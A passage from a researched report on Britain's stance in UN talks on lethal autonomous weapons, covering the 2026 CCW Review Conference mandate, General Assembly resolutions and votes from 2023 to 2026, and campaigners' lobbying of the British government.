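The chair issued a new rolling text in June and a draft final report in July, then held three rounds of consultations in August on further changes. When he opened the last session on 31 August, he told delegates they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He asked them not to repeat positions everybody already knew.

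During that session Brazil delivered an updated statement, which it had drafted with Ireland and Norway, for 47 states that still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Britain was probably not among the 47, or among the wider 76. It had stayed out in 2025, and what it said a few days after the 2026 statement suggests that it had not changed its position.

The group adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on the cuts described earlier. Human Rights Watch still thought the weakened text was a good enough basis for starting negotiations. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue its work, but it did not recommend negotiations.

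The following week the CCW parties held a preparatory meeting for the conference. Britain did not take part in the general debate on the first day. On the second day, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, it welcomed the report as a milestone and looked forward to "a new mandate" that built on the results. The British delegate did not say whether that meant a mandate to negotiate. Other delegations were more specific:

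| State | What it wanted next |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol; another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything |
| France | More expert work, possibly as negotiations, on terms that every state could accept |
| Britain | A mandate that built on the report, kept the consensus and could win broad support |
| United States | Several years of more frequent expert meetings, with subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
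| Russia | A forum for discussion, with no new prohibitions or restrictions |

Britain's position was close to those of Japan and South Korea, which also stressed continued talks within the CCW. Britain was more cautious than France, another nuclear-armed permanent member of the Security Council, which said openly that the next mandate could be for negotiations. Just before Britain spoke, the Russian delegate said that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Britain's policy of preserving consensus therefore left little room for a treaty, regardless of whether British officials wanted one.

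### The Seventh Review Conference

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute about observers, the category that includes campaign groups. Russia had warned of the dispute in September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) records Russia's demand that non-governmental groups keep to their areas of expertise and make no accusations against states. Such a rule would prevent campaigners from naming a government that blocked the talks.

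Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations before the conference. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

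Løvold described how that proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed, and "consider and formulate" had reappeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then dropped the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

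At about two on Saturday morning, an even weaker text appeared. It proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but did not specify whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to the quoted phrase and to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text contained neither, and states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

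The Associated Press reported that states are to complete this work by 2028. The wording goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But any party can still block the text and, later, its adoption as a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

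Article 36 had foreseen much of this in September 2025, when it criticised Britain and wrote that Russia, the United States or others might well veto negotiations, or insist on negotiating "something other than a legal instrument". The forecast also partly defends Britain's decision not to sign the 42-state statement. Its signature would not have removed the Russian veto, and 16 NATO members signed without gaining a mandate to negotiate. But signing would have deprived the opponents of some political cover and made it clearer that Russia and the United States were resisting most of their peers.

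The day after the conference ended, Iain Overton of the British charity Action on Armed Violence wrote in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026) that governments had failed to agree binding rules after 13 years of talks.

Britain's part in the final bargaining is unclear because the text changed in a closed-door meeting. Løvold and activists cited by the Associated Press blamed Russia and the United States, and neither account mentioned Britain's position. In September, Britain had requested a new mandate within the CCW that built on the GGE's report and that every party could accept, and the result was close to this. But that is poor evidence that British diplomacy produced the result, since Russia and the United States openly pushed for an outcome at least as weak.

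## What did the campaign ask of Britain at the General Assembly, and how did Britain vote?

In New York the campaign could ask Britain to do something specific, such as sign a joint statement or vote for a resolution. In October 2022 Britain and 69 other states endorsed a joint statement on autonomous weapons that Austria had coordinated. UNA-UK and its colleagues in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already called on Britain to join, and UNA-UK described the result as the largest cross-regional statement on the subject so far.

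The 70 states committed to work towards "internationally agreed rules and limits". They also recognised that states were converging on the two-tier approach. Britain could sign this without supporting a treaty, because a state can observe that others are converging without joining them, and agreed rules might take the form of a political declaration. In the same year ministers told the Bishop of Oxford that they would not support a two-tier treaty. UNA-UK welcomed Britain's decision to sign but did not claim to have caused it. Britain might well have signed without the campaign, since so many other states did.

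### The 2023 letter to James Cleverly

The statement was meant to pave the way for a resolution that Austria planned to table in autumn 2023. Members of the UK Campaign started lobbying for the resolution months ahead. In June, the Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems asked Richard Moyes of Article 36 for a single recommendation, and he said that Britain should join the resolution. The UK Campaign had already told the inquiry that the government should take part in "any and all international processes" on regulating these weapons.

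Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador to the UN, told UNA-UK's Ben Donaldson that autonomous weapons were one of two big areas of concern Britain would look at, the other being nuclear weapons. But UNA-UK pointed out that James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, only briefly mentioned accountability for decisions in battle at the Security Council debate that followed, and did not refer to autonomous weapons.

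The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 30 September. WILPF's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) urged Britain to support the resolution after ten years of talks "without concrete outcomes". A few days later, UNA-UK and other human rights organisations in Britain published their open letter to Cleverly. They presented the vote as a chance to respond to the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026, which over 90 states already supported in some form, according to UNA-UK. They also held the government to its stated ambition of being "at the forefront of global regulation on technology".

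The campaigners wanted Britain to co-sponsor the resolution as well as vote for it. Co-sponsorship was the more demanding request, because a co-sponsor puts its name to a text before the vote and helps win support for it, while a yes vote alongside 160 others attracts little notice.

The Foreign Office's reply, which UNA-UK published in late October, did not commit Britain to either. According to UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks*, officials wrote that Britain was "considering the resolution seriously" and had "engaged with the co-sponsors on the text". They welcomed the draft's acknowledgement of progress under the CCW and maintained that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

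The UK Campaign called it "incredible and grossly inadequate" that the government would not state its position only days before the vote. It said that pointing again to the deadlocked CCW was "a position without credibility". It also noted that the government did not mention the 2022 joint statement in either the reply or its evidence to the Lords. The complaint was fair, since Britain had endorsed that statement only a year earlier and the new resolution built on it.

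Sunak was about to host a summit on AI safety and had just said in a speech that Britain had "a global responsibility" to address the risks of AI. The campaigners asked him to act on that responsibility by co-sponsoring. By then UNA-UK listed 25 co-sponsors besides Austria. Ten were NATO members, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but Britain was not on the list.

The First Committee approved the resolution on 1 November 2023. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) lists the five states that voted against it (Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia) and the eight that abstained. Britain is in neither group, nor is it among the opponents and abstainers that Human Rights Watch listed after the full Assembly adopted the text on 22 December. Britain therefore either voted yes or did not vote, and a yes is much more likely because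 its officials had worked on the wording with the sponsors.

The campaign apparently got the vote it wanted from Britain, but not the co-sponsorship. It is hard to credit the letter with the vote, because Britain would have stood out more by abstaining. The United States also voted for the resolution, while making clear that it did not support a parallel process to the CCW. So did Australia, Japan and Poland, which all described the CCW as the best forum.

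### What Britain voted for

The Assembly has since adopted two more resolutions on the subject. Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Main decision | First Committee | Full Assembly | Britain a co-sponsor? | Britain's final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Not as of late October | Probably yes |
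| 79/62 (2024) | Set up informal consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| 80/57 (2025) | Urged CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | Probably yes |

The roll-call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records that Britain voted yes in 2024. The United States and France also voted yes. Six NATO members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye) abstained, as did Ukraine. Britain was less cautious than several of the allies closest to Russia, but it was hardly a leader, since 165 other states also voted yes.

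Britain probably voted yes again in 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the vote total but not how each state voted. However, only 13 states voted against or abstained in the full Assembly, and Britain had by then publicly praised the Geneva work that the resolution supported.

None of these votes committed Britain to a treaty. In the first resolution, the Assembly asked for a report and put autonomous weapons on its agenda for the following year. According to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023), the UK Campaign acknowledged that this was not a call for negotiations but still considered it a "significant step forward" towards a legal framework.

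In the second resolution, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" for a binding instrument, wording that a state could accept without supporting such an instrument. The resolution contained no mandate to negotiate because a few states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed one, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

The third resolution went a little further, calling on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". A state that voted for those words would find it awkward to argue that negotiations should never happen. But the wording set no date, left the work in Geneva, where any party could block it, and did not specify that the instrument should be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the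 text did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiating a treaty.

The 2025 draft had 31 co-sponsors, including Austria, and Belgium was the only NATO member among them. Britain's absence was therefore much less unusual than it had been two years before, when Germany, Italy and others were co-sponsors.

### Votes on separate paragraphs

A state can abstain on the parts of a resolution it dislikes and still vote for the whole, so votes on individual paragraphs can be more informative than the final vote. The First Committee held 11 such votes in 2023. For three of the paragraphs, the UN report lists every state that voted against or abstained, and Britain is not among them. These paragraphs referred to a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology, invited campaign groups and companies to submit their views, and committed to returning to the subject in 2024. Russia voted against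 all three.

South Africa abstained on the paragraph that asked states for their views, because it thought states had already given them in Geneva. Fifteen other states also abstained, but the report does not name them. A British abstention would have been most interesting on this vote, because it concerned whether the Assembly should develop its own discussion.

In later years, votes on individual paragraphs show more unease than the final votes on whole resolutions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a record kept by WILPF's disarmament programme, lists 21 abstentions in the full Assembly on the ninth operative paragraph of resolution 79/62 and 15 on the whole text, so at least six states abstained on the paragraph but not on the resolution. The whole text received 166 votes in favour and the paragraph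 134, but most of the difference came from delegations that did not vote on the paragraph.

These figures do not show whether Britain was one of the six. Britain is also not listed separately among the states that explained their votes that year. The United States spoke for a group of states that Reaching Critical Will does not name, and France spoke for itself.

Britain took a more prominent role in 2025, when it delivered an explanation of vote on behalf of a group of states, according to Reaching Critical Will's record for that year, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote* (2025). Governments use these short speeches to record reservations or to say how they understand a text they support. The group's main concern was probably to protect the Geneva talks, since that had been the theme of a statement Britain helped to organise in New York six months earlier.

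### The Secretary-General's report and Starmer's speech

The report the Assembly requested in 2023 came out in August 2024. According to Human Rights Watch, it drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some of which wrote jointly, and 33 from the International Committee of the Red Cross and civil society groups.

After the 2023 vote, Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK said the government should relay the public's humanitarian, ethical and security concerns to the UN, "not just the voices of those with a vested interest" in the technology. The British submission mostly defended existing law and the CCW, so it did little of what he had asked.

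A month after the report, Keir Starmer spoke to the General Assembly about the lack of agreed rules on military AI. He also said the arms control framework had "begun to fall away", and promised "the UK will lead again". Campaigners had reason to be pleased, because British officials had said for years that the rules already existed. But Starmer did not say in those remarks whether new rules should be binding, or where states should agree on them.

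Lord Browne did not get a clearer answer to his question that October. A year later, Article 36 used the speech to criticise the government, blaming a lack of political direction that it said left policy to the "knee-jerk anxiety" of officials.

Britain's conduct did not match the speech, but one passage in a wide-ranging speech is weak evidence that ministers had ever decided to change the policy. Britain's voting record does not suggest that they had. The Labour government voted for resolution 79/62 that December, but the Conservative government had almost certainly voted for the first resolution, and neither vote required Britain to move closer to a treaty.

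### The New York consultations, May 2025

The consultations that Britain had voted for took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, and ninety-six states attended. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* described them as the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York. The Assembly had opened the meeting to states outside the CCW, and the agenda included ethical and security questions that campaigners thought the Geneva talks had neglected.

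Britain joined a statement by 21 states, which an Australian diplomat delivered on the first day, just after the GGE chair's briefing. According to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the states called the GGE "the international community's best opportunity to make progress". They warned that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards", because the issues were complex and the group had the military, technical and legal expertise to deal with them.

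The 21 states described the New York meeting as a chance to tell other UN members about the work in Geneva and invite them to join the CCW. Campaigners had a broader purpose in mind. They hoped that states outside the Geneva talks would help shape the rules, and that the Assembly might eventually negotiate them.

Article 36 said that Britain was one of the statement's leaders and that its real aim was to "foreclose the possibility" of discussing autonomous weapons away from Geneva. The wording supports much of this reading. The 21 states opposed a separate process and reminded the sponsors of a promise to hold the consultations in support of the GGE's mandate. But they did not object to the meeting itself, and Britain had voted to hold it. "Foreclose" therefore describes their position on future negotiations in New York better than their position on a two-day discussion.

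Nine of the May statement's 21 supporters, including France, Germany and Italy, joined the call that September for CCW negotiations based on the chair's draft. At least these nine both defended the Geneva forum and wanted to negotiate there. Britain signed the May statement but not the September call, so Article 36's criticism of Britain has more force than its criticism of the May statement alone.

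Britain also has no separate entry for either day among the speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), although Canada, Germany, South Korea and Sweden all spoke individually as well as backing the group statement. The British campaign group Article 36 spoke twice at the meeting, which covered legal, humanitarian and ethical questions that the UK Campaign had been raising in London for years.

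The states that wanted to keep the work in Geneva got most of what they wanted that autumn. In resolution 80/57 the Assembly only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not arrange another round of consultations. Stop Killer Robots regretted this, and described the resolution as an attempt to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome. Britain and its partners had argued for much the same thing in May, but the sponsors had their own reasons to avoid a clash with the Geneva talks, where many of them were pressing for negotiations and the GGE had less than a year left.

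The First Committee appears to have adopted a fourth resolution in autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total that matches no earlier vote on the subject. If that is the committee's total, support rose by seven votes from the year before and was one short of the 164 the first draft received in 2023.
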